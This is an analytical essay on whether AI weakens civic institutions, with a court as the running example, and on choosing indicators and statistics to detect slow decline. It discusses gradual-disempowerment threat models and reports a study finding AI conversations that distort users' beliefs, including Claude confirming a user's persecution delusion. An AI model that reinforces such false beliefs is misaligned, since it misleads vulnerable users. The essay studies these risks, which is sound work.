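- Loss of popularity may simply follow an unwelcome decision. A court that strikes down a popular law can fall in the polls and keep its legitimacy, as long as the government obeys the ruling.

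Officials may also present erosion as reform. An agency that stops explaining its refusals, for example, could call the change simplification. To tell erosion from reform, one can ask whether someone with the authority to change the agency's function did so openly, and whether anyone still does the old job for the people who need it.

### A court that decides faster

Suppose the judges of an administrative court start using AI to draft their judgments. Before that, they wrote their own reasons in nearly every case, and the median case took 14 months. Four years later, the median case takes five months, and the judges sign the AI's draft unchanged in 70% of cases.

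If the court's function is to settle disputes correctly and promptly, it now performs that function better, provided its decisions are as accurate as before. Independent judges could check the accuracy by deciding a sample of the cases again. But someone might define the function as a judge personally reasoning through each case. The court would then have declined by definition, and no evidence about outcomes could show otherwise. The monitor should therefore define the function before anyone sees the figures.

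Accountability is harder to judge. The losing party learns why it lost from the judge's written reasons, and a higher court can use them to find mistakes. Judges have long signed text that their clerks drafted, so it can't matter much who drafts the reasons. It matters more whether the reasons address the evidence in the case and whether the judge based the decision on them. A fluent draft may omit a document that should have changed the result.

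Hartzog and Silbey describe a worse case, in which a judge imposes an unusually long sentence because an AI system calculated it, and she cannot explain the calculation. They object that nobody can hold the court to account for such a sentence or predict whether the next defendant would get the same. They also doubt that statistics can capture whether someone "takes responsibility". The first two objections are strong against an unexplained number but weaker against a drafted judgment, because the parties can read and attack its reasons.

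So the faster court has not necessarily eroded, but it should be watched. It would have eroded if, over several years, its judgments left more and more of the parties' main arguments unanswered, or if its judges could no longer decide a case when the software was down. Under the definition, a lasting loss of accountability counts as erosion even if the court has become faster and no less accurate. The monitor should report gains and losses separately, because in a single score for court quality the nine months saved could hide the missing reasons.

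### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, argue that AI weakens civic institutions even when people use it as its designers intended. They say institutions need expertise that passes from one generation of staff to the next, identifiable people who make and answer for decisions, and enough contact between colleagues to sustain a common purpose. They argue that AI damages all three.

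AI weakens expertise because staff practise less when software does the work. They lose skills when the software is right, and newcomers never acquire them. Its errors either take up staff time to repair or reach the public. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, but self-reported effort is only indirect evidence of lost skill. Their claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is already out of date, but the argument about skills doesn't depend on it, because staff have less reason to practise as the software improves.

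Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI short-circuits decisions by moving moral choices to the people who build the system. When a filter decides which medical bills an insurer pays, the patient sees only a higher bill, and no employee has had to defend the rule behind it. Automation also removes chances for someone to object. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm. But human involvement is not always enough. In the Robodebt and Horizon scandals, people objected and their superiors carried on.

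Finally, AI isolates people, because workers who take their questions to an agreeable chatbot get less practice in handling disagreement with colleagues. In one survey that Hartzog and Silbey cite, 54% of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less creative, and 42% as less trustworthy. These results are evidence of annoyance at bad work, and perhaps of damaged working relationships, but they do not show that an organisation became worse at its job.

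Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". This does not follow even if all three effects are real, because institutions might adapt, and Hartzog and Silbey themselves call adaptation institutions' greatest strength. In one example from their article, commercial legal databases offered universities discounts if law schools trained students to use them, and universities responded by building free public databases. Their main example of decline is also hard to interpret. The US Department of Government Efficiency used AI to analyse federal data, but it also removed staff whose role was to question decisions, which would weaken an agency with or without AI.

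### Compared with what, and since when

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that Hartzog and Silbey never state the baseline for their comparison. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to compare institutions that use AI with ideal ones. Real courts are slow and expensive, and real newspapers make mistakes. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between an imperfect chatbot and no help at all, so comparing the chatbot with a competent lawyer is irrelevant.

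Perlman is right about this, and Hartzog and Silbey partly concede it when they write that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". A monitor should therefore compare a court that uses AI drafts with the same court before it used them, including its delays. Perlman's reply does not establish what that comparison would show.

The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for the online journal Jotwell, points out that the decline began before AI, which he thinks is speeding it up. Polls had shown falling trust in institutions for years. Horwitz also cites the *New York Times* in 2020, when news reporters protested against the editor of the separate opinion pages and the publisher gave in. He takes this as a sign that staff no longer accepted the roles the paper had depended on.

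Horwitz's point implies that a monitor should compare the rate of decline before and after AI arrived. Suppose the share of a tribunal's decisions that answer the claimant's main argument was falling by one percentage point a year before AI. If it keeps falling at that rate, there is no sign that AI made a difference, however low the share gets. If it starts to fall by three points a year, AI may be speeding up the decline, although something else could have changed at the same time.

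### States that no longer need their citizens

Hartzog and Silbey study what happens inside organisations. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that larger systems, such as states and economies, serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, so they cannot neglect them too badly.

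A state needs its citizens. Their work produces most of its tax revenue. Its soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse orders, and its officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

AI could reduce governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from the companies that own them. If software did more of the policing and administration, governments would rely on fewer people who could refuse an order. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies and governments would adopt AI when it was cheaper or when their rivals had it. Citizens might still vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring them.

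Other parts of society can help correct this, since the state regulates companies, the press exposes the state, and voters punish both. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also flow the other way, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Some remedies would only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The economy, culture and the state would also face the same incentives to adopt AI at the same time, so all three could weaken together.

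The reasoning is careful, but it is a prediction about conditions that do not yet exist. Kulveit and colleagues report that wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. As long as that share holds, the state needs its workers, so a decline in a court or an agency today must have some other cause.

### Is an AI state like an oil state?

The closest thing to historical evidence in the argument is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from outside sources such as oil revenue. It needs little tax from its citizens, so they take less part in politics. It can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded by AI profits could behave similarly.

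Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Oil money may therefore harm institutions mainly where they are already weak. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government kept taxing citizens heavily and so still depended on them. Political scientists still disagree about how much of the difference between countries oil money explains.

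The analogy is also imperfect because an AI company, unlike an oil field, can move abroad or lobby a minister. A government that lived on taxes from a few such companies might come to depend on them rather than on no one. But the analogy could understate the danger. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and clerks, and if AI replaced those as well, citizens would have less leverage than they have had in any rentier state so far.

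Pensioners offer a better test of whether people without economic leverage can keep political influence. Most of them no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose labour the state does not need. It is only partly reassuring, because workers also have reasons to protect pensions, since most have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect a population if the state needed hardly anyone's labour.

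### Harms that accumulate

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that could happen without a crisis. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Most writing on existential risk from AI is instead about a sudden takeover by a system far more capable than people.

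Her model comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one place spreads to others, feedback amplifies it, and beyond some threshold a small additional shock changes the whole system. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. For example, fake documents have become so convincing that people can no longer verify what they read. The scenario is a thought experiment, not an estimate of how likely these events are.

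For monitoring, the useful claim is that an institution's resilience can fall while its everyday performance looks normal. Suppose a tribunal's computers fail for a week in 2028 and the staff clear the backlog within a month. After the same failure in 2034, they need five months because the people who could decide cases unaided have left. The tribunal's monthly figures might have been the same before each failure.

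Kasirzadeh does not say where the threshold lies and leaves that to other research. Without a threshold, a year with no collapse does not count against the hypothesis, which allows for any number of quiet years beforehand. The claim about falling resilience is easier to test, because researchers can check whether recovery times are getting longer.

### What both accounts leave out

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences offers the most detailed criticism of both accounts. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback only where it makes matters worse. People in their scenarios watch the decline without organising against it. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI.

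Jedlička adds that both accounts assume AI will spread in roughly the same way everywhere. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws, labour relations and welfare systems, so the results are likely to differ. They also depend on how people interpret AI. If workers blame AI for layoffs, they may organise against it even if the real cause was a bad business decision.

The criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, but its overall trend is still towards greater fragility. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect competition to displace those who hold out and AI surveillance to make protest harder. However, they assume this outcome without testing it. The historical cases also support both sides, because power looms and threshing machines spread despite the riots. Jedlička says the direct impact of those revolts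 was often short-lived, accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and does not estimate how often resistance succeeds.

His argument weakens forecasts of a smooth slide towards permanent disempowerment more than the modest claim that a particular court could lose expertise over ten years, since few people protest about the reasoning in tribunal decisions. It also suggests that a monitor should record countermeasures as well as damage. Suppose researchers warn that AI drafts are weakening judgments, and parliament responds by requiring judges to write the decisive passages themselves. If no decline follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the new rule may have prevented the decline. Only a dated record of the rule would let anyone consider the second possibility.

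### The case that AI strengthens institutions

The same tools might make institutions better at their work. The effect on access to justice is the easiest to measure, because courts count their cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million filings in American federal civil courts from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. About 14% of the later complaints that did not use a standard form appeared to involve AI, based on their writing style.

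If AI helped people who previously had no way to bring a valid claim, more of them should now be getting a remedy. Cohen-Sasson found no evidence that plaintiffs without lawyers won more often. Courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that appeared to be AI-assisted, and those cases ended earlier. People with weak cases may be more likely to rely on AI, so this does not prove that AI made the complaints worse.

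It is also uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a working paper by Shah and Levy that attributes a similar rise to AI. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when household debt was growing. The share of people without lawyers had also risen from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. The critique also questions the software Shah and Levy used to detect AI-written text, because such software can mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI. More hopefully, it notes that people without lawyers in their data now lose 6% less often and settle 3% more often than before ChatGPT. A settlement can be a real remedy that a count of court victories would miss.

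*From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls AI "double-edged" for people without lawyers. It can make an incoherent complaint readable, but it can also invent legal authorities, and there seems to be no research on whether these users can judge the quality of its writing. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI will not make legal outcomes cheaper by default, partly because opponents can use it too. If a landlord and a tenant can both produce 40 pages in an evening, each has more to answer and the judge has more to read. The evidence so far supports the claim that more people are reaching court without a lawyer, but it does not yet show that AI is helping them get justice.

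Some argue that AI could improve administrative capacity by helping agencies model the effects of a policy, handle more cases with the same staff and find their own mistakes. The tool that researchers tested on Dutch student finance data to look for hidden discrimination is a small piece of evidence for this. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Schmitz and Bryson under which agencies would use AI only if named people remained accountable, staff could verify the results, and the system did not undermine the agency's legitimacy or its care for the public interest. Hartzog and Silbey reasonably doubt that officials under pressure to save money would keep to such conditions, but a monitor can check whether they do.

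In journalism, software can compare a politician's claim with years of speeches, court records and statistics in minutes, which a local paper with four reporters could never do by hand. The case for such software rests more on lower costs than on measured results. AI also makes false reports cheaper to produce, so a newspaper could check twice as many claims and still fall behind.

### What each account predicts

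Nearly all of these accounts predict faster service, so observing it cannot show which is right. Even Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have efficient services and less petty corruption while its citizens lost influence. The accounts differ more in their predictions about unaided skill, objections, remedies and recovery.

| Mechanism | What one should see if it is real | What would count against it |
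|---|---|---|
| AI weakens expertise | Staff who have used AI for years do worse than their predecessors on cases they handle without it | Unaided performance stays level, including among new recruits |
| AI short-circuits decisions | Staff question fewer drafts and miss more of the errors that auditors plant in them | Staff catch as many planted errors as before, and managers still change rules in response |
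| AI isolates people | Colleagues consult each other less, and more mistakes get through that a second opinion would have caught | Colleagues talk less about routine matters but just as much about hard cases, and mistakes do not increase |
| States depend less on citizens | As wages supply a smaller share of tax revenue, governments respond less to ordinary voters, perhaps after a delay | Governments stay responsive for many years after that share has fallen sharply |
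| Economy, culture and state weaken one another's checks | As AI companies grow richer, courts, regulators and the press less often succeed in correcting them | Corrections remain as frequent and effective as before, relative to the number of abuses |
| Small harms accumulate | Organisations take longer to recover from shocks of similar size, and failures spread further | Recovery times stay the same or shorten as AI use grows |
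| AI widens access to justice | More people with valid claims obtain a remedy, without longer delays for others | Filings rise but remedies do not, or backlogs cancel the gain |
| AI adds administrative capacity | Agencies make fewer wrong decisions on the same budget and correct them sooner | Decisions become faster, but errors become more frequent or last longer |
| AI improves fact-checking | Newsrooms catch more errors before publication and correct the rest sooner | False reports grow faster than checks, or reporters repeat the software's mistakes |

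Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same institution. A tribunal might give more claimants a remedy while its judges lose the ability to work without software. A monitor that had stated only a hypothesis of benefit, or only one of harm, would miss one of these changes.

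## Choosing indicators of institutional health

Nobody can test a prediction such as "judges will question fewer drafts" until someone decides what to count. In the administrative court described earlier, the obvious indicator is the share of AI drafts that judges change before signing, which is 30%. The court can measure this because its document system stores both the draft and the signed judgment.

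Suppose the share of drafts that judges change falls from 30% to 9% within three years. At the start, 40% of drafts contained a mistake worth correcting, and judges corrected three-quarters of those drafts. The share would fall to 9% if a newer model made such mistakes in only 12% of drafts and judges still corrected three-quarters of them. It would fall just as far if the drafts were no better than before but judges corrected only 22.5% of those with mistakes. The court's records would therefore look the same whether the software had improved or judges were checking less carefully.

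Auditors can measure how well judges check AI-drafted judgments by planting a mistake in each of 100 drafts, such as a wrong date or a missing medical report. They count the mistakes judges catch and correct the rest before any judgment is issued. If judges catch 75, the true rate probably lies between 66% and 82%, so auditors could detect a later fall to 50% but could not tell a fall to 70% from chance. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because a judge who spots every wrong date might still miss an omitted report.

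### Five candidates for the court

The table applies the same questions to five indicators that a ministry might consider. The delays are rough estimates.

| Indicator | What else could move it | How soon it would move | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that judges change | Better software, easier cases, a new house style | Within weeks | Judges alter a few words in every draft |
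| Reversals on appeal | Fewer losing parties appeal; the higher court changes its case law or uses the same software | After one to three years | The court rests its reasons on findings that higher courts rarely disturb |
| Judge's time per case | Less typing, simpler cases, staff shortages | At once | Judges leave files open on the screen |
| Share of main arguments that the reasons answer | Longer submissions, new legal rules on what reasons must contain | Within months | The software mentions every argument without dealing with it |
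| Public trust | One notorious case, the general mood about politics | Unpredictably, perhaps after years | The court runs a publicity campaign |

The number of reversals depends partly on who appeals, even though it seems the most objective of the five indicators. Suppose the court gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, half of the people it wrongs appeal, and the higher court corrects 80% of those cases, making 40 reversals. If the court later gets 150 decisions wrong but only a fifth of the people it wrongs appeal, and the higher court still corrects 80% of those cases, there will be 24 reversals, a 40% fall even though mistakes have risen by half.

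Time per case is ambiguous for a different reason. A judge who used to spend two hours reading and four hours writing may now spend two hours in total and still read as carefully as before. The court could log how long a judge has the evidence open before opening the draft, which is closer to what the ministry wants to know. But the ministry could damage judges' independence by timing their reading, so the court should keep these logs to itself.

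To assess the reasons courts give, two lawyers can read each judgment alongside the parties' submissions and mark whether it explains why the losing side's main argument failed. If 85% of a sample of 200 judgments do, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Samples of that size could detect a fall of 12 points over four years, but not a fall of three points in one year.

Researchers disagree about whether to use surveys of public trust as an indicator. Skaaning and Hudson (2026), in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*, leave surveys of the general population out of their indices because few cover enough countries and years, people apply different standards, many know little about how institutions work, and some are afraid to answer honestly. Shah, in *Recentring the demos in the measurement of democracy*, replies that ordinary people's experience is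 at the core of democracy and seldom reaches policymakers. A survey about one court doesn't need to compare countries, but most people still have no experience of the court. The ministry would learn more by asking people who have just lost a case whether they understand why.

### What democracy indices measure

Existing indices would save the ministry much of this work if they measured the same things. Skaaning and Hudson describe the 2026 version of the annual indices from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm. These combine 155 indicators from 23 data sets into scores for 174 countries, from 1975 to 2025. The data include expert surveys, researchers' scores of countries against fixed standards, and direct observations such as voter turnout.

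Two of the indices concern courts. The judicial independence index uses seven indicators, covering the independence of higher and lower courts, the government's compliance with rulings, and the separation of powers. The access to justice index includes fair trials, judicial corruption, and whether women and men have secure access to the courts. No indicator in either index measures whether judges read the file or answer the parties' arguments. If judges signed AI drafts without reading them, the court could keep its high scores as long as the government obeyed its rulings and the judges took no bribes.

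The way indicators are combined makes this kind of decline harder to see. For most of the indices, Skaaning and Hudson assume that all the indicators reflect one underlying quality, and they generally leave out any that correlate weakly with the rest. This is sensible when several imperfect sources describe the same thing. But if AI weakened a court's reasoning and left its independence intact, an indicator of reasoning would fall while indicators of independence stayed the same, and the method would tend to exclude it.

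Skaaning and Hudson also advise against using the indices to assess particular reforms. They warn about scores since 2013 that rely heavily on expert surveys, because too few experts rated some countries. In North America and in northern and western Europe, this has tended to pull some scores down towards the world average. A European ministry could therefore conclude from a lower score that its courts had declined, when the cause was a shortage of experts.

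Most scores come with a margin of error, but it covers only one standard deviation on either side, about 68% of the likely values. If two countries had the same true score and equally large, independent errors, their ranges would not overlap about 16% of the time. A reader who took every gap between ranges as a real difference would therefore see many differences that do not exist.

### The dispute over expert judgement

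The largest source for these indices is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to it, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). Typically, at least five experts rate each indicator for a country. V-Dem reports that more countries have declined than improved on its democracy indices over the past decade. Freedom of expression has fallen most, and the rule of law is deteriorating in what V-Dem calls a worrying number of countries.

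The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic. Their paper *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) examines facts that require little judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections. Ruling parties lose about as often as they did in the late 1990s, and leaders do not evade term limits more often. More journalists are in prison, but fewer die for doing their job. Little and Meng suggest that the experts who rate countries may have become stricter after years of alarming news. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are always harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

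Little and Meng accept that leaders may have moved to subtler methods that such facts do not capture. Their evidence is also mostly about elections, so it is of little use for assessing courts. A country could change its government at every election while its judges gradually stopped reading the evidence in their cases.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether experts' views of global democracy bias their ratings of their own country. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question on global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated their country 0.31 on average and the second group 0.35, a difference that chance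 could explain. The same prompt did lower ratings of local restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63. The scores that experts had previously given to V-Dem also followed their view of their own country more closely than their view of the world.

Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism is unlikely to drive the measured decline. Their result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the plausible effect on the democracy ratings ranges from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, which includes a drop as large as the one for restaurants. One survey question is also a much weaker influence than ten years of headlines. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* also reports that American experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts, but that comparison cannot reveal a bias both groups share.

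Replacing the experts with language models does not solve the problem. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found that some models consistently rated countries lower than V-Dem's experts did, and others rated them higher. The models were least useful for the countries on which experts disagreed most.

A guide from Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends recording specific events, such as pro-democracy protests or a leader's anti-democratic statements. People can agree more easily on whether an event happened than on how free a country is. But a gradual change, such as a court answering slightly fewer arguments each year, may produce no event to record.

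The lawyers who read the court's judgments could change their standards too. After years of articles about bad AI judgments, they might mark a text more harshly in 2032 than they would have in 2028. The ministry can check for this by removing the dates and mixing older judgments into each year's sample. If readers in 2032 give the 2028 judgments lower marks than readers gave them in 2028, standards have shifted, and the ministry can adjust for it.

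### Measures designed for AI

Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence as society depends on them less, propose measures for three areas:

- Economy: AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; and how much money those systems spend unsupervised.
- Culture: the share of widely consumed content that people mainly created, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are.
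- Politics: the complexity of legislation, AI's role in law, policy and security, and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

They would also track how a change in one area affects the others, for example by examining AI's part in lobbying.

Most of these measures would show how much a society uses AI, not how much influence people have lost. If AI drafts most of a court's judgments, the judges may have more time for difficult cases, or they may have stopped deciding cases themselves. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful uses from harmful ones as an open research question. They also acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. Legislative complexity is a particularly doubtful measure, because laws grow more complex for many reasons and AI may help citizens understand them.

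Little has changed since. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and suggested only that long-term studies might one day detect it. Figures on AI use are worth collecting anyway, for example in the register of AI tools described earlier.

CORDA, a pilot index from 2026, scores 27 countries on how vulnerable their democracies are to AI. It uses 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 on the general health of democracy. The indicators fall into five groups: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, state capacity and polarisation. Higher scores mean lower vulnerability, and they range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark.

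The pilot measures vulnerability because damage to a democracy may be hard to reverse once it is measurable. This is a reasonable aim, but a country's score, low or high, does not show whether AI has harmed it. Nobody can check whether the scores predict anything until some of the countries have had time to decline. The ten highest scores all belong to liberal democracies, partly because the general indicators were included to make authoritarian states lose more points than democracies with the same level of AI.

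The pilot focuses on political actors who exploit AI and does not cover the kind of decline the ministry fears. The team lists unintended harm as a subject for later versions. The pilot also leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch.

### How an average can hide a weak point

CORDA's overall score is the ordinary average of its five parts. The choice of average matters when a country or court is strong in most respects and weak in one. Suppose two courts are marked out of 100 for accuracy, speed, access, cost and the reasons given for decisions. Court A gets 20 for its reasons and 90 for everything else, while Court B gets 70 for everything. The ordinary average puts Court A ahead, 76 to 70, despite its low mark for reasons.

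The arithmetic mean adds the marks and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, so one low mark pulls it down further:

Court A, arithmetic: (90 + 90 + 90 + 90 + 20) / 5 = 76

Court A, geometric: (90 × 90 × 90 × 90 × 20)^(1/5) ≈ 67

Court B scores 70 on both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. Court A therefore ranks above Court B on the arithmetic mean and below it on the geometric mean, even though neither court has changed.

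The same thing happened to New Zealand in the CORDA pilot, where it ranked 10th of 27 with the arithmetic mean and 19th with the geometric mean because its polarisation score was weak compared with its others. The ranking hardly changed when the team tried other weights or other ways of filling in missing data.

The arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. If Court A's mark for speed rose from 90 to 100 while its mark for reasons fell from 20 to 10, its arithmetic mean would stay at 76, but its geometric mean would fall from 67 to 59. The arithmetic mean is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks no amount of speed can excuse missing reasons.

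Skaaning and Hudson multiply their scores for the competitiveness of elections and the right to vote, rather than averaging them, because representative government needs both. Scores of 0.9 for competition and 0.3 for suffrage give a product of 0.27, while the average would be a much higher 0.6.

A geometric mean is zero if any one indicator scores zero, and many indices set their scales so that the worst performer gets zero. A court could then score zero overall because it was slightly slower than every other court.

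Another reason to report the five marks separately is that no formula can settle how many decisions without stated reasons a gain in speed would justify. International IDEA likewise publishes no overall democracy score and advises users not to calculate one. If parliament insists on a single number, the ministry can print the lowest of the five marks beside it.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

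Records of how people use AI might show a loss of independent judgement before any court statistic does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who worked on the study, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

Researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They call this disempowerment *potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they did next. One model filtered out conversations where these harms were unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped and summarised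 the results, so the researchers did not have to read individual conversations.

Severe potential was rare. Anthropic gives these rates:

- Distorted beliefs: about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion of persecution.
- Moral judgements left to the AI: about 1 in 2,100.
- Personal decisions and actions left to the AI: about 1 in 6,000.

At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It appeared in about 3% of those about law and government.

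These figures make the ratings look more precise than they are. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A moderate case rated as severe would pass, and because severe cases are so rare, a few such errors could change their measured rate considerably. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

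Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models but continued gradually over several months.

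The people who give feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations. They rate 400 of them because the model failed at a simple task, and 50 of the other 600 are worrying, so the worrying share is 5%. If a better model reduces the simple failures to 100 and nothing else changes, users rate only 700 conversations and the share rises to about 7%. Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation and the possibility that users have become more willing to discuss personal problems, but do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

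Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them. Judges who say they are satisfied with their drafting software may likewise not have noticed what they have stopped doing.

The study by Sharma and colleagues rates single conversations, so it measures individuals. Privacy rules prevented the team from following a user from one conversation to the next, and consumer chats do not show who belongs to which organisation. A judge might ask for 30 drafts a week in polite, factual exchanges, and the study would rate every one "none" while the court gradually lost the ability to work without the drafts. The study does not count a loss of skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill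 to see the world accurately or act on their values, but for a court the loss of skill is itself the harm.

Conversely, thousands of people might take bad advice about their relationships without any effect on how courts decide cases. A court could adapt the method to its own logs, for instance by checking how often judges state a view of the case before they ask for a draft. It would have to keep those logs confidential because they would contain deliberations.

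### A short set for the court

The ministry can cover the main risks with six indicators. The sample sizes are suggestions for a court that decides a few thousand cases a year.

| Indicator | How to collect it | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that judges catch | Auditors plant 100 a year | It separates better software from less checking |
| Quality of work without AI | Each judge decides two closed cases a year unaided, and outside judges mark the results | It shows whether expertise survives, especially among new judges |
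| Main arguments answered | Lawyers read 200 judgments a year, mixed with older ones and undated | It shows whether losing parties still get an explanation |
| Decisions that other judges would change | Outside judges decide 100 random cases again each year | It measures accuracy without depending on who appeals |
| Share of losing parties who appeal | Court records, by type of case | A fall may mean that people have given up |
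| Time to clear the backlog after a computer failure | Court records, or a planned week without the software | It shows whether the court can cope with a shock |

The court should also record how many judgments AI drafts and how long cases take, so that the ministry can see the benefits as well as the risks. The share of drafts that judges change and the time per case take little effort to record, so they are worth keeping as prompts for further questions. They should not become targets, because judges could meet them without doing better work.

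The indicators are more informative together. If judges catch fewer planted mistakes but outside judges still agree with their decisions, the software is probably good and the judges have come to rely on it. The court's decisions are then accurate for now, but could get worse if the software does. A fall in appeals may mean that losing parties are more satisfied, if the judges' reasons also answer more of their arguments. If the reasons are becoming less thorough, those parties may have lost hope.

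Outside judges will never agree with every decision, even in a healthy court. If they disagree with 12% of the decisions made before the court used AI, the ministry should compare later disagreement rates with 12%, not zero. A sample of 100 cases has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so detecting a small change takes several years of results.

Someone other than the court should draw the samples and plant the mistakes, since a court that chose its own cases could pick the ones it handled best. This work is expensive. If two lawyers each spend an hour on every judgment, reading 200 takes 400 hours a year, and deciding 100 cases again takes far longer. A ministry with a smaller budget could begin by planting mistakes and reviewing the reasons given in judgments, and have cases decided again only every third year.

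Before the software arrives, the ministry has to test how well judges work without it. Once they have used it for a few years, nobody can find out how well they would have done without it at the start. The review of old judgments can wait, because they stay in the archive, where lawyers can read them and outside judges can decide the cases again at any time.

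## Separating AI's effect from other causes over years

Even with good indicators and an early baseline, a slow decline is hard to tell from ordinary variation. For example, the share of main arguments that a court's reasons answer might start at 0.85 and fall by 0.005 a year, while random variation in the yearly readings has a standard deviation of 0.03. Noise of that size is realistic, because sampling 200 judgments produces a standard deviation of about 0.025 on its own.

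### How long a slow decline takes to show

The ministry can fit a straight line through the yearly readings and test whether it slopes downwards. If the noise in one year is independent of the noise in the next, the standard error of the slope (the typical size of the error in the estimated yearly change) is

SE = σ / √(T(T² − 1)/12)

where σ is the noise and T the number of annual readings. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true slope has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With these figures, that takes about 15 annual readings. By the last one, the index has fallen from 0.85 to 0.78.

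Noise often lasts longer than a year. A vacant post or a run of complex cases can depress two or three readings in a row, which then look like a trend. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) found in environmental data that the number of years needed to detect a trend depends strongly on the size and persistence of the noise. *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (Matalas and Sankarasubramanian, 2003) calculated how much persistence increases the variance of an estimated slope. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5, the variance roughly triples, and the ministry needs about 22 readings instead of 15.

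These figures are illustrative approximations and are slightly too low for short series. With half the noise, about 10 readings would be enough, while a decline half as steep would take about 24. In each case, the court would probably replace its software several times before it had enough readings for the test.

### What else could explain the decline

A statistically significant slope would show that the court has declined, but not why. A budget cut, a pandemic or a new law can affect every court in the country around the time AI arrives.

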